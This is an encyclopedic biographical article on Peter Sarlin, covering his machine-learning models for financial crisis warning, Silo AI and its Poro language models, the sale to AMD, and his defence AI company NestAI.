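# Peter Sarlin: from models of financial crises to Silo AI, AMD and European defence AI

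## Academic career and machine learning for financial crises

Peter Sarlin is a Finnish machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who built statistical models to detect warning signs of financial crises. He co-founded the Helsinki company Silo AI in 2017 and sold it to the American chipmaker AMD in 2024. He now chairs NestAI, which works on AI for defence, and Qutwo, an AI and quantum software company. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in example data and applies them to new cases, without a programmer writing out the rules. A large language model is a neural network (a web of simple computing units whose connection strengths adjust during training) that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. Sarlin's academic work used models far smaller than large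 language models, mostly on tables of economic figures.

### Training and posts

Zalando's *Prof. Dr. Peter Sarlin* (2026), a CV on the German online retailer's corporate site, gives the fullest set of dates. Sarlin took bachelor's and master's degrees in economics at Åbo Akademi University in Turku between 2007 and 2009, then worked on a doctorate at the Turku Centre for Computer Science until 2013. The CV lists the doctorate as computer science with a focus on machine learning, while Aalto University lists it as information systems science. Either label fits his thesis, *Mapping financial stability* (2013), which applies machine learning to the supervision of the financial system. RiskLab's *Peter Sarlin, PhD* also lists periods of study at the London School of Economics, the Stockholm School of Economics and Stockholm University.

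Sarlin's academic job titles are harder to establish. Zalando's CV lists a professorship at Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki from 2014 to 2022. Hanken's undated notice, *Peter Sarlin named Professor of Practice*, gives a more specific title, for a post that links researchers with outside organisations. The notice mentions Silo AI, so the appointment dates from 2017 or later. Sarlin's papers list a Hanken affiliation from 2015 at the latest, so he probably held an earlier post there, and the CV seems to combine the two. Aalto University, where the CV lists him from 2022, also uses the title "professor of practice", which the German CV translates as *Honorarprofessor*. Only *Peter Sarlin*, a speaker biography from the Helsinki start-up conference Slush, calls him a "tenured professor". It doesn't name a university, and neither Hanken's notice nor Aalto's supports the title.

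Slush also lists visiting and research posts at Imperial College London, the London School of Economics, the University of Technology Sydney, Goethe University Frankfurt, Pavia, Stockholm, Halle and Cape Town, without saying which were professorships. RiskLab calls Sarlin a "research associate" in London, Halle and Cape Town. Slush refers to "tenures" at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), while Hanken and RiskLab describe him as an external consultant to both and to several national central banks, including those of Finland, Germany and the Netherlands.

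Sarlin also founded and directed RiskLab Finland, a research centre at Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Helsinki. RiskLab's *People* page lists associates from the Dutch central bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. With the board and the Bank of Finland, RiskLab ran an annual conference on measuring such risks.

### Maps of financial stability

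Sarlin was a student when the global financial crisis began. *Mapping the State of Financial Stability* (Sarlin and Peltonen, 2011) cites work from 2006 and 2008 in which neural networks beat a standard statistical model at predicting currency and debt crises. Sarlin and Peltonen's own contribution was to make the output of such a model visible. Sarlin therefore overstated his role when he told Aalto University that financial supervisors' modelling tools had failed, "which is why I introduced machine learning into the field".

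An early-warning model is a statistical model that signals when a country or bank is likely to enter a crisis within a set period. In 2011 the usual kind was the logit model, which adds up a country's indicators with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. Sarlin and Tuomas Peltonen, an economist at the ECB, argued that fixed weights poorly capture how crises become disproportionately likely as weaknesses accumulate, and that a single probability does not show supervisors where the danger comes from.

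They turned to the self-organizing map, a neural network that the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. It arranges data with many variables on a flat grid so that similar cases lie close together.

1. Lay out a grid of nodes. Each node holds one number for every variable, like an invented typical case. The starting values follow the two directions in which the data vary most.
2. Compare every real case with every node, and assign the case to the node nearest to it in value.
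3. Move each node to a weighted average of the cases: mᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ hᵢⱼ. Here mᵢ is the node, xⱼ is a case, and the weight hᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²) shrinks with the distance dᵢⱼ on the grid between node i and the node that case j belongs to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times while the radius σ shrinks.
5. Group adjacent nodes into a few clusters.

The weighting in step 3 produces a map because neighbouring nodes are adjusted partly to the same cases and so end up alike. If the radius is zero, neighbours don't affect each other and the procedure becomes ordinary clustering. If the radius is very large, the grid is too stiff to follow the data.

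Sarlin and Peltonen's study covered 28 economies from 1990 to 2010, 10 advanced (counting the euro area as one) and 18 emerging, and treated each country in each quarter as one case. Of the 14 indicators, eight were domestic, including credit growth, share prices, inflation and the government deficit, and six were global. To date the crises, they built an index of stress in each country's money, share and currency markets. They counted a crisis when the index rose above its own 90th percentile, which gave 94 events. During training they also labelled quarters as before, during or after a crisis. The finished map had 137 nodes in four regions: pre-crisis, crisis, post-crisis and tranquil. To assess a country's risk, one finds the node nearest to its current indicators and checks how often the quarters there were followed by a crisis within 18 months.

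They trained both models on data up to early 2005 and tested them on the period from then to mid-2009. The map and logit performed similarly. On the training data, the map missed 19% of pre-crisis quarters and raised false alarms in 31% of the others, while logit missed 31% and raised false alarms in 19%. The two models therefore did equally well if both errors are given the same weight. On the later data, the map matched or beat logit at every warning horizon except 12 months, and logit was almost useless at six months. In a revised version of the paper, Sarlin and Peltonen (2012) described the two models only as "on par".

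The case for the map therefore depends on what supervisors can see in it. It showed the world economy entering the pre-crisis region at the start of 2006 and the crisis region at the start of 2007. Its weakness was that aggregate data could hide crises in individual countries. In early 2010 it placed the euro area in the tranquil region, although banks and governments on the periphery were in open crisis, because the larger economies outweighed them in the average. Sarlin and Peltonen concluded that supervisors need to look at each country separately.

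A standard self-organizing map pools all quarters and has no time axis, so a country's history appears as a line across the grid. In *Self-Organizing Time Map*, Sarlin (2012) trained a separate column of nodes for each period. He started each column from the final values of the previous one to keep the orientation stable, then placed the columns side by side in date order. The resulting map shows change over time from left to right and the range of conditions among countries from top to bottom. Sarlin tested the method on artificial data and on poverty and development figures. He conceded that the paper did not compare it numerically with rival methods, because there was no common measure for comparing them.

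Sarlin applied the time map to the 2007–2009 crisis in *Decomposing the global financial crisis* and refined it in *Automated and Weighted Self-Organizing Time Maps* (2013) by weighting countries by stock market size. Structural change in the indicators began in 2008, peaked in 2009 and reversed in mid-2010, so the time map recorded a crisis already under way and would have given little warning of it. Sarlin built it because prediction had failed to avert major crises and supervisors needed to explore which risks were building up "this time".

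Sarlin (2014) argued in *Macroprudential oversight, risk communication and visualization* that the analytical tools for such oversight did little to help people understand their results. Macroprudential oversight means watching risks to the financial system as a whole, whereas older supervision watched one firm at a time. After 2008 governments set up new bodies for this purpose, but many could do little more than issue warnings and recommendations, so communication was almost their only instrument. Sarlin offered a web platform, VisRisk, with interactive plots, maps and network diagrams. As in his thesis, the aim was to discipline the judgement of experienced officials and leave the decision with them.

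### The usefulness measure

A supervisor who follows an early-warning model can miss a crisis or raise a false alarm, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Scores that allowed for this already existed; Sarlin and Peltonen used one in 2011. Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, revised it to take account of how rare crises are. He also expressed the result as a share of what a perfect model would achieve, and let errors about important countries count for more. Leaving that last refinement aside, the loss is

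L = μ·T1·P1 + (1 − μ)·T2·P2

where T1 is the share of pre-crisis periods that the model misses, T2 is the share of calm periods that it wrongly flags, P1 and P2 are the frequencies of pre-crisis and calm periods, and μ is the weight on missing a crisis. A supervisor with no model can still choose to signal never, at a cost of μ·P1, or always, at a cost of (1 − μ)·P2. Usefulness is what the model saves compared with the cheaper of those:

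U = min(μ·P1, (1 − μ)·P2) − L

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, and Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, print the same formulas. (One sentence in the 2017 paper swaps the two weights; its table and equation have them right.)

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 country-quarters, 100 precede a crisis. A model flags 70 of those and 90 of the other 900, so the share of missed pre-crisis quarters (T1) is 0.3 and the share of false alarms (T2) is 0.1. At μ = 0.9, a missed pre-crisis quarter has nine times the weight of a false alarm, and the loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036. Never signalling and always signalling would each give a loss of 0.09, so the model's usefulness is the difference, 0.054, or 60% of the maximum. At μ = 0.5, the model's loss is 0.06 but never signalling gives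 only 0.05, so usefulness is −0.01 and the supervisor would do better to ignore the model. With these flags, the model is useful only if μ is between about 0.56 and 0.96.

Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that results under Sarlin's formula change too much with small changes in μ and that policymakers would find it hard to use. The example supports the first objection, since raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 with the same flags reduces usefulness from 60% of the maximum to 27%. They preferred their own simpler loss, θ·T1 + (1 − θ)·T2, which leaves out the frequencies.

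Sarlin and Gregor von Schweinitz, of the Halle Institute for Economic Research, later showed that the two losses differ only by a constant factor when their weights correspond. In the example, μ = 0.9 corresponds to θ = 0.5, so the same supervisor looks neutral on Alessi and Detken's scale but nine times as concerned about missed crises as about false alarms on Sarlin's. The choice between the two losses is therefore practical and depends on whether officials can set weights more reliably for individual mistakes or for error rates. Sarlin's version has the advantage that its weight need not change when crises become more or less common.

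### Combining models

With a common score, Sarlin could compare methods directly. Markus Holopainen and Sarlin tested how well 12 methods recognised the period 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis. They used quarterly data on 15 EU countries from 1976 to 2014, which included 15 systemic banking crises, and set μ at 0.8. They also combined the methods, for instance by averaging their probabilities, either equally or with more weight on methods that had done well on the training data.

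They ran three increasingly strict tests. In cross-validation, they split the quarters at random into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. In the real-time test, they re-estimated every model each quarter from 2005 on, using only earlier data. They then repeated the real-time test on 500 random resamplings of the training data to see how much the scores depended on chance. The table gives usefulness as a share of the maximum.

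| Method in Holopainen and Sarlin | Cross-validation | Real time | Real time, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all methods | 84% | 77% | 67% |
| Simple average of all methods | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Neural network | 88% | 76% | 39% |
| Nearest neighbours (judges a quarter by the most similar known ones) | 93% | 78% | 37% |
| Logit | 54% | 48% | 20% |
| Support vector machine (draws the widest boundary between classes) | 92% | 75% | 12% |
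| Best single indicator | 6% | −39% | −30% |

Holopainen and Sarlin concluded that machine learning generally beats conventional statistics. The last column supports a narrower claim, because logit scores above the support vector machine there and the neural network's lead over logit is within the margin of error. The averages perform far better. They and a rule that picks the method with the best past performance were the only entries significantly better than anything except the single indicator. The very high cross-validation scores are probably partly due to the random split, which, as Holopainen and Sarlin warn, can put one quarter in the training data and the almost identical next quarter in the test data.

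Even the real-time test somewhat overstated the models' performance, because they were trained on labels that were not yet known. A forecaster in 2006, for example, could not know that 2006 would turn out to be a pre-crisis year. When Holopainen and Sarlin removed these labels, average usefulness fell from 46% to 32% for single methods and from 77% to 67% for the combinations, but the ranking barely changed. They also had to drop an indicator for this run, which may explain part of the fall.

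### Objections, and what became of the work

The hardest problem is the small number of crises. The whole comparison is based on fifteen, and the real-time test covers essentially one wave of them. Sarlin usually responded in two ways, neither of which increases the number of crises. He pooled countries, on the assumption that a crisis in one is informative about others, and he averaged over methods so that no single lucky fit would decide the result.

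In *Bank distress in the news*, Rönnqvist and Sarlin (2016) took a different approach to the scarcity of crises. They used 6.6 million news articles and 243 events of bank distress or government rescue. An earlier version, Rönnqvist's *Detect & Describe* (2015), put the number of banks at 101, all large and European. A neural network first learned from the unlabelled text to represent each sentence as a list of numbers. It then learned from the events, using sentences that named a bank around the date of its trouble. Most of the learning therefore required no examples of crises. Large language models are trained in the same order, first on general text and then on scarce labelled examples. Unlike the earlier models, the network detected distress that the press was already reporting and extracted the passages that described it, which is useful to an analyst but too late for early warning.

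A related danger is overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data and then fails on new cases. Sarlin and Peltonen guarded against it in 2011 by keeping the map small, since a map with one node per case would fit the past perfectly and predict badly. Sarlin's own usefulness measure had encouraged modellers to choose the probability at which to sound the alarm by maximising usefulness on past data. In 2017 Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed that this practice also overfits, or "finds signal in noise". The threshold also moves whenever new data arrive, so a country can trigger the alarm although nothing about it has changed.

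Their remedy was to fix the threshold in advance. If a crisis has probability p, the expected loss is μ·p without an alarm and (1 − μ)·(1 − p) with one, so the supervisor should signal whenever p exceeds 1 − μ, which is 20% when μ = 0.8. The rule needs no past data, but the model's probabilities must be unbiased. They claimed better predictions on new data in the working paper, but weakened this to "similar or better" in the journal version, *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2021).

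A warning can also affect whether a crisis occurs. Sarlin and Peltonen accepted that a public false alarm can cause the crisis it predicts and do as much harm as a missed one. Conversely, if officials heed a warning and prevent the crisis, the next data set records a false alarm. Sarlin replied that a signal is a call for internal investigation, where a mistake does little harm, and Holopainen and Sarlin justified μ = 0.8 on that ground. This is a fair answer for a model used only inside a central bank, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2014 case for communicating risks widely to the public. If warnings are public and both errors are equally harmful, μ is 0.5, the value at which the model in the worked example was worse than having no model.

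Sarlin moved from research to business in 2017, and his research has since had a modest influence in the specialist literature. The 2013 loss-function paper had 71 citations in the EconPapers catalogue in December 2025. Hanken's research portal lists 55 for the journal version of the map study, Sarlin and Peltonen's *Mapping the state of financial stability*, and 20 for the time-map study of the crisis. Rönnqvist and Sarlin described the usefulness measure, which one of them had invented, as common in distress prediction. Citations do not show whether any central bank relied on the maps routinely, and the ECB published the papers in its working-paper series with the usual notice that the views were the authors' own.

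By the time Sarlin left the university, VisRisk and an online tool for the model race already belonged to a firm called infolytika. Hanken lists him as founder of Infolytika Ventures, an "AI-focused venture builder", and of Almax Analytics, a London company selling AI for capital markets. The 2021 threshold article lists his affiliations as RiskLab, Hanken and Silo.AI.

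## Silo AI and its sale to AMD, 2017–2024

Silo AI, which called itself a "private AI lab", employed machine-learning researchers and at first earned its income mainly from research and development for large businesses. It later trained open language models for Finnish and the other Nordic languages on a public supercomputer that runs on AMD chips. AMD bought the company in August 2024 for about $665 million in cash.

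### Founding

Silo AI grew out of Infolytika Ventures, a consultancy Sarlin founded in 2011. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* from early 2025, he said he moved back to Finland in 2017 and chose to expand the consultancy's work instead of returning to a professorship. Silo AI's launch announcement, *Transforming Business with Artificial Intelligence*, dates the idea to February 2017, when Sarlin and Tero Ojanperä, a former chief technology officer of Nokia, decided at the Finnish prime minister's AI seminar to work together.

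Four others joined them as co-founders. Johan Kronberg had headed the accounting firm PwC in Finland, Juha Hulkko had founded the technology company Elektrobit, and Ville Hulkko had co-founded Valossa, which makes AI for analysing video. Kaj-Mikael Björk ran a department at Arcada, and the announcement credits him with starting RiskLab Finland, the research centre that Sarlin directed. Only Sarlin and Björk came from universities. The other four knew how large companies buy technology, which mattered because Silo AI would depend on contracts with such companies.

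Ojanperä was the first chief executive, with Sarlin as executive chairman and chief scientist. After a year and a half they swapped roles, and Sarlin ran the company from then on. It had completed more than 50 projects by the time of the swap, according to Silo AI's *Tero Ojanperä becomes Chairman and Peter Sarlin steps in as CEO*.

### What the lab sold

The launch announcement called the business "artificial intelligence as a service". A typical client had data and a problem but too few machine-learning specialists, so Silo AI's researchers built a model and fitted it into the client's product or operations. The earliest clients were in finance, media and transport. By 2022 they included Allianz, Danske Bank, Philips, Rolls-Royce, Sandvik and the United Nations, according to Altor (2022), a Swedish private-equity firm that invested in Silo AI that year. Clients chose most of the questions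 the researchers worked on, so for its first five years Silo AI was closer to an engineering consultancy than a research lab, though it employed an unusual number of PhDs.

For example, Silo AI supplied Philips, the Dutch maker of medical equipment, with AI that helps doctors diagnose cancer and runs inside Philips's own devices, according to Techzine's *AMD targets Europe with acquisition of Silo AI for 665 million*. Sarlin later recommended this approach more generally, telling The Innovator that the companies that win from AI are those that build it into their products to find new revenue. The Techzine article doesn't name the device or give the model's accuracy. It also mentions driving aids in Honda, Mitsubishi and Rolls-Royce cars, but the client lists give only "Rolls-Royce", which could equally mean the separate company that makes engines.

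The table gives the revenue and profit figures from Startup Map Cologne's *Silo.AI*, a database entry that labels them as estimates.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | under €1m | loss of under €1m |
| 2018 | €1.0m | – |
| 2019 | €3.0m | – |
| 2020 | €6.0m | – |
| 2021 | €12.1m | €1.2m profit |
| 2022 | €14.3m | €1.5m loss |
| 2023 | €16.7m | – |

Altor confirmed 2021 revenue of just over €12 million. The figure for 2023 is less certain, since M&Insights' *US semiconductor manufacturer AMD (publ.) acquires Silo AI* (2024) puts it at €21 million, with about €30 million expected for 2024. Altor counted more than 240 employees in June 2022, and Silo AI (2023) listed more than 300 experts in slides from October 2023. About half held doctorates in both cases. On either 2023 revenue figure, Silo AI earned about €55,000 to €70,000 per expert that year, which left little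 profit after salaries.

### Funding and acquisitions

Sarlin told The Innovator that Silo AI raised no venture capital and "bootstrapped until 2022", meaning it grew on its own income. However, Business Finland, Finland's state innovation agency, gave it a grant or loan under the Growth Engine scheme for a platform to connect companies that needed AI skills with people who had them (*Growth Engine company Silo.AI brings artificial intelligence to business use*, 2019). The investment firm M&M Growth Partners also held a stake, and two of its partners joined the board in 2018, according to Pääomasijoittajat's *M&M Growth Partners Celebrates Successful Exit as AMD Acquires SiloAI*. Sarlin's account is fair as far as large venture-capital rounds go, but clients were probably not the only source of money.

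Altor invested in Silo AI in June 2022. According to Altor's *Accelerating human-machine collaboration*, it had looked for the biggest trends in technology, ranked AI first and then looked for a company. Its announcement gives neither the sum nor the size of the stake, but Nordic9's *Silo AI in an equity deal backed by Altor* (2022) calls it a minority stake. The founders remained major shareholders. The money was for expansion abroad, acquisitions and Silo OS, the company's in-house tools for building and running AI systems.

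Sarlin said that buying "a few companies" fuelled Silo AI's growth. In July 2023 it acquired Combient Mix, the AI subsidiary of Combient, a network of 35 large Nordic companies that included Ericsson, H&M and Saab. Silo AI (2023) announced a partnership with the whole network at the same time, so the deal brought access to possible clients as well as staff. Estimated revenue growth nevertheless slowed after Altor's investment, from at least 100% a year up to 2021 to 18% in 2022 and 17% in 2023. A consultancy grows mainly by hiring, and Sarlin said the new capital was meant to turn Silo AI into a product business.

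### SiloGen, Poro and Viking

The main new product was SiloGen, a unit that offered companies language models, tools to adapt them and ready-made applications for common tasks. Silo AI also trained and published its own models. The first was Poro (Finnish for "reindeer"), which it developed with TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku. Sarlin wrote the paper on Poro with seven co-authors.

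*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) addresses a shortage of Finnish text for training language models. Developers were by then training large models on a trillion or more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fewer than six million people speak Finnish as their first language, and the team had only about 32 billion tokens of it that they could legally share. Earlier research had found that the benefit of repeating the same text falls off quickly after about four passes. FinGPT, an earlier family of Finnish-only models, was trained on eight passes through its data, and its version with 13 billion parameters scored worse than the one with 8 billion, apparently because there was too little Finnish text for the larger model.

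The team therefore trained Poro 34B, which has 34 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text. Finnish text, repeated four times, made up about 13% of this, English a little over half, and computer code almost a third. The team expected much of what a model learns from English and code to carry over to Finnish. Many researchers instead believed that each added language uses some of the model's capacity and weakens the others, an effect known as the "curse of multilinguality". To limit this effect, the team used only two human languages, which share an alphabet. They also added 8 billion tokens of English–Finnish sentence pairs, each written as a request to translate followed by the translation, so that the model would connect the two languages.

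The table shows average benchmark scores, where higher is better. Llama, MPT and Falcon were open models of similar size trained mostly on English, and StarCoder was a specialist model for code.

| Model in Luukkonen and colleagues | Finnish | English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 66.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| Llama 33B | 53.4 | 60.0 | 37.7 |
| MPT 30B | 53.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
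| FinGPT 13B | 48.9 | 32.9 | – |
| StarCoder | 45.6 | 35.4 | 49.1 |

Poro was clearly the best in Finnish, and it overtook FinGPT after a tenth of its training, when it had seen far less Finnish than FinGPT. This is good evidence that the non-Finnish text helped. How much each ingredient contributed is unknown, because the team lacked the resources to train comparison models with one ingredient left out. Poro was also more than twice the size of the largest FinGPT model, which may account for part of its lead.

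The Finnish benchmark also had a weakness. It consists of multiple-choice questions, many of them translated from English, and two of the English-centred models beat FinGPT on it. Luukkonen and colleagues suspected that these models couldn't write Finnish. They gave each model 100 Finnish news headlines and thesis titles to continue, five times each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose the better of two texts. GPT-4 compared every pair twice, with the order reversed, and a model won only if it was chosen both times. Llama beat Poro in no more than 2% of cases, which confirmed the suspicion. Poro, which was trained on a mix of languages, was more capable than FinGPT but did not write more fluent Finnish. Luukkonen and colleagues wrote that it fell "narrowly" behind on news, but by their own figures the larger FinGPT model won 53% of those comparisons and Poro about 34%.

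Poro also translated well. On 100 test sentences from English into Finnish, it scored 37.6 on a measure of overlap with human translations, against 37.3 for Google Translate and 35.3 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score came from another study, and GPT-4 reached 37.5 when the team ran the test themselves. They warned that the sentences were short and simple.

Poro mattered to AMD mainly because the team trained it on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD graphics chips (processors that do many calculations at once, which suits neural networks). Most open-source software for training large models was written for chips from Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival, so the team used a version from the FinGPT project whose core routines had been converted from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to ROCm, AMD's equivalent. Training ran at about 174,000 tokens a second, or about 66 days for a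 trillion tokens. The computing time came from CSC, Finland's national computing centre, and some of the funding came from the EU, so the private lab's best-known work relied heavily on public resources.

In May 2024 Silo AI released a model from its second family, Viking, which added Danish, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish. The company's stated goal was a model for every EU language. In 2025 AMD's Silo AI team and TurkuNLP replaced the original Poro with Poro 2, which they built by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on Finnish. Newer general-purpose models have overtaken Viking.

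### The sale to AMD

AMD announced the purchase on 10 July 2024 and completed it on 9 August. The sellers were Altor, Silo AI's founders and managers, and some minority investors, according to the sellers' law firm, Krogerus (2024). Sarlin stayed on to lead the team within AMD's AI group. TNW's *US chip giant AMD to buy European LLM leader Silo AI* (2024) pointed out that models he had called part of "Europe's digital infrastructure" would belong to an American company, and he has had to answer that objection ever since.

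AMD (2024) said in its July announcement that Silo AI would help customers build AI on AMD hardware and improve the open-source software for training and running models on it. AMD had already bought two smaller AI software companies, Mipsology and Nod.ai, and invested more than $125 million in a dozen others within a year. When the Silo AI purchase was completed, Vamsi Boppana, the head of AMD's AI group, said the company was investing in "both the talent and software capabilities" that its customers needed, and mentioned Silo AI's experience of training models on AMD chips (AMD, 2024).

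Neither statement gives competition with Nvidia as a reason for the deal, although the August notice lists Nvidia's dominance among the risks to AMD's business. Techzine and TNW both linked the deal to that competition, and the link is convincing. Techzine put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at nearly 98% and reported that AMD's latest chips were competitive and cheaper. If so, AMD's weakness was largely in software, and Silo AI had engineers who had already trained large models without Nvidia's software.

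AMD's accounts also suggest that it was paying mainly for people. Its annual report for 2024 records a purchase price of $553 million after closing adjustments, transaction costs and deferred pay. The report values Silo AI's identifiable intangible assets, such as technology and customer relationships, at only $19 million. AMD also took on $43 million of net liabilities. That left $577 million of goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets. AMD attributed this goodwill to Silo AI's workforce of about 300, which comes to roughly $1.9 million each. Accounting rules exaggerate the contrast because they require a buyer to include a workforce in goodwill rather than list it as a separate asset. Still, a low value for the technology makes sense, since anyone could download Poro and Viking for free. Consulting income cannot explain the price either. M&A Insights calculated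 it at 29 times revenue for 2023.

AMD called Silo AI "the largest private AI lab in Europe", using the company's own phrase. Silo AI had called itself the largest in the Nordics after 18 months and "one of Europe's largest" when it bought Combient Mix, then dropped the "one of" by October 2023. It didn't say how it measured size, but it most likely counted staff. "Private" excludes universities and public institutes, and presumably labs owned by listed companies, such as Google DeepMind in London. A ranking by staff would include people who were building features for clients, and it wouldn't measure the quality of a lab's models.

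Söderlund (2026) reported in *Finska AI-miljardären tar sitt bolag till Sverige* that Sarlin's own share was 2.7 billion Swedish kronor out of about 7.5 billion. That is 36%, or about $240 million of AMD's price. PostScriptum, the family office that manages and invests Sarlin's wealth, paid €44.5 million in corporate tax for 2024, as MTV Uutiset reported. At Finland's 20% rate, that implies a taxable profit of about €222 million, or about $240 million at the time of the sale. This roughly matches his reported share, but PostScriptum may have had other income that year, and the sellers did not necessarily receive the full $665 million.

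## AMD, NestAI, Qutwo and the foundation since 2024

Sarlin ran Silo AI as a unit of AMD for about a year and a half after the sale. During that time he gave money for professorships in Finland, invested in other technology companies and founded NestAI, which makes software for drones and military command posts. He left AMD in early 2026, around when his next company, Qutwo, came to market.

### AMD Silo AI and OpenEuroLLM

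Sarlin became a corporate vice president of AMD and remained chief executive of the unit, now called AMD Silo AI. AMD had bought it to help customers build AI on AMD chips, and most work of that kind stays inside the customers' systems. The unit's public work was mainly on language models. It worked on Poro 2 and took part in OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for all official EU languages and several others.

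OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates it, and Sarlin was co-lead at the launch. The budget is €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. That excludes the project's time on Europe's public supercomputers. In 2025 the project and HPLT, an earlier EU effort to collect text from the web, published 38 small models of about two billion parameters, each trained on a single language. Researchers use them as a baseline for judging training data. They are far smaller than Poro and are not the large multilingual models the project promised.

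Sarlin left AMD between early December 2025 and March 2026. Nokia (2025) gave his title as chief executive of AMD Silo AI on 20 November 2025, as did Business Finland's *NestAI’s develops physical AI for unmanned systems* (2025) on 5 December. The CV that Zalando published in March 2026 lists his time at Silo AI as ending that year. The Mainstream's *AI startup QuTwo aims to prepare enterprises for the quantum computing era* also reports that he had stepped down. For at least half a year, he led part of an American chipmaker while chairing NestAI, a defence company that he had founded, in his own words, to "safeguard Europe's sovereignty".

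### Foundation PS and PostScriptum

In January 2025 Sarlin announced a gift through his charity, Foundation PS, to fund a new AI professorship at each of 13 Finnish universities. The gift also supports the ELLIS Institute in Finland, part of a European network of machine-learning researchers. The University of Helsinki's *Peter Sarlin makes substantial donation to strengthen AI research in Finland* lists universities with specialisms well outside computer science, such as the University of the Arts and the National Defence University. It also lists Aalto and Hanken, where Sarlin has taught, and Åbo Akademi, where he studied. The professors form a network of "PS Fellows", which the foundation plans to keep supporting.

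The university calls the gift "substantial" but does not give a sum. Söderlund puts the foundation's spending on AI research in Finland and Europe at €10 million. If all of it went to the professorships, each university would get about €770,000, but the actual amount must be lower because the ELLIS Institute also gets a share. That would pay for a professor for some years but not endow a permanent post, so the universities will presumably have to take over the salaries.

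PostScriptum, the family office, invests for profit, mainly in European AI companies. Söderlund credits Sarlin with investing early in three Swedish start-ups: Legora, which makes AI for lawyers; Lovable, whose users build software by describing it in plain language; and Tandem Health, which drafts doctors' notes. PostScriptum also holds stakes in two Finnish quantum-computing companies, IQM and QMill, according to TechCrunch's *Before quantum computing arrives, this startup wants enterprises already running on it*. PostScriptum was the first backer of NestAI and Qutwo.

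These investments are connected. A co-founder of IQM also co-founded Qutwo, and Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, later invested in Qutwo. Such connections help a young company find staff and investors quickly, but they also mean that some people vouching for Sarlin's new companies already had business ties to him.

### What NestAI builds

NestAI started development in early 2025 and announced itself that September. Patria, the Finnish defence manufacturer, gives 2024 as the founding year, but Nokia and Sarlin's CV give 2025. NestAI first described itself as a lab for physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, with uses in logistics and inspection as well as defence. By May 2026 it called itself "a European AI lab for defence".

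NestAI's product is NestOS, which the company calls an operating system for the battlefield. One part runs on unmanned vehicles and handles tasks such as navigating and coordinating with other vehicles. Another part supports command and control, which means following a battle and issuing orders. This part merges data from drones, field devices and intelligence systems into one picture, and suggests or automates the next step. NestAI describes the software as open and modular, so that an army can connect equipment from several manufacturers and replace one manufacturer without starting again.

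The word NestAI uses most often is "adaptive". According to Nokia (2026), the AI "continuously learns from operational data". This could mean that a drone changes its own behaviour in flight, or that engineers collect data from missions, retrain the software and send out an update. The second is more likely the main method, since Patria mentions "forward-deployed engineering", in which a supplier's engineers work alongside the users. Retraining between missions is also easier to control, because someone can test each version before troops rely on it.

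Testing would still take a lot of work. Sarlin's research on crisis models had shown that re-estimating an alarm threshold on new data can trigger a warning for a country where nothing has changed. Similarly, a target-recognition program may classify the same vehicle differently after retraining, so an army would need to test each new version before using it.

### Money, customers and the Finnish state

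Nokia and Tesi, the Finnish state's investment company, together invested €100 million in NestAI in November 2025. Nokia had just set up a defence unit and wanted software to go with its military networks. In July 2026 the two companies described three joint products:

- NestOS running over 5G networks that troops can carry with them, so that commanders depend less on fixed masts.
- Mission-planning tools that include Nokia's models of radio coverage and so show where a unit would lose its connection.
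- Drone detection that combines NestAI's tracking software with a Nokia technique for sensing objects through the network's own radio signals.

Nokia calls these "operational capabilities" in its announcement but also says they are "being developed". The announcement includes no field results, so the capabilities are best regarded as work in progress.

The Finnish state is involved in almost everything NestAI does. Business Finland paid for some of its early research, and Tesi, a state investment company, is a shareholder. The Finnish Defence Forces became one of its first partners in autumn 2025, and Patria, which is 50.1% state-owned, has put NestOS on its drones. This support gives NestAI access to soldiers and test grounds that few start-ups have. But because the state has an interest in NestAI's success, Finnish contracts are weaker evidence of the product's quality than a purchase by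 a foreign army would be.

NestAI does not yet appear to have announced a large foreign order. On 30 June 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Finland's defence ministry and the Estonian Defence Forces, covering shared knowledge, joint development, training and technical cooperation. The letter contains no financial commitments, according to Puolustusvoimat's *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026).

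The company is nevertheless expanding abroad. In August 2026 it announced an office in Sweden, with a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists planned for 2027, according to Evertiq's *Peter Sarlins försvarsbolag NestAI expanderar till Sverige* (2026). A research and development centre in Latvia followed in September, according to nra.lv's *NestAI” paplašina darbību Latvijā, lai attīstītu aizsardzības mākslīgo intelektu NATO austrumu flangā* (2026).

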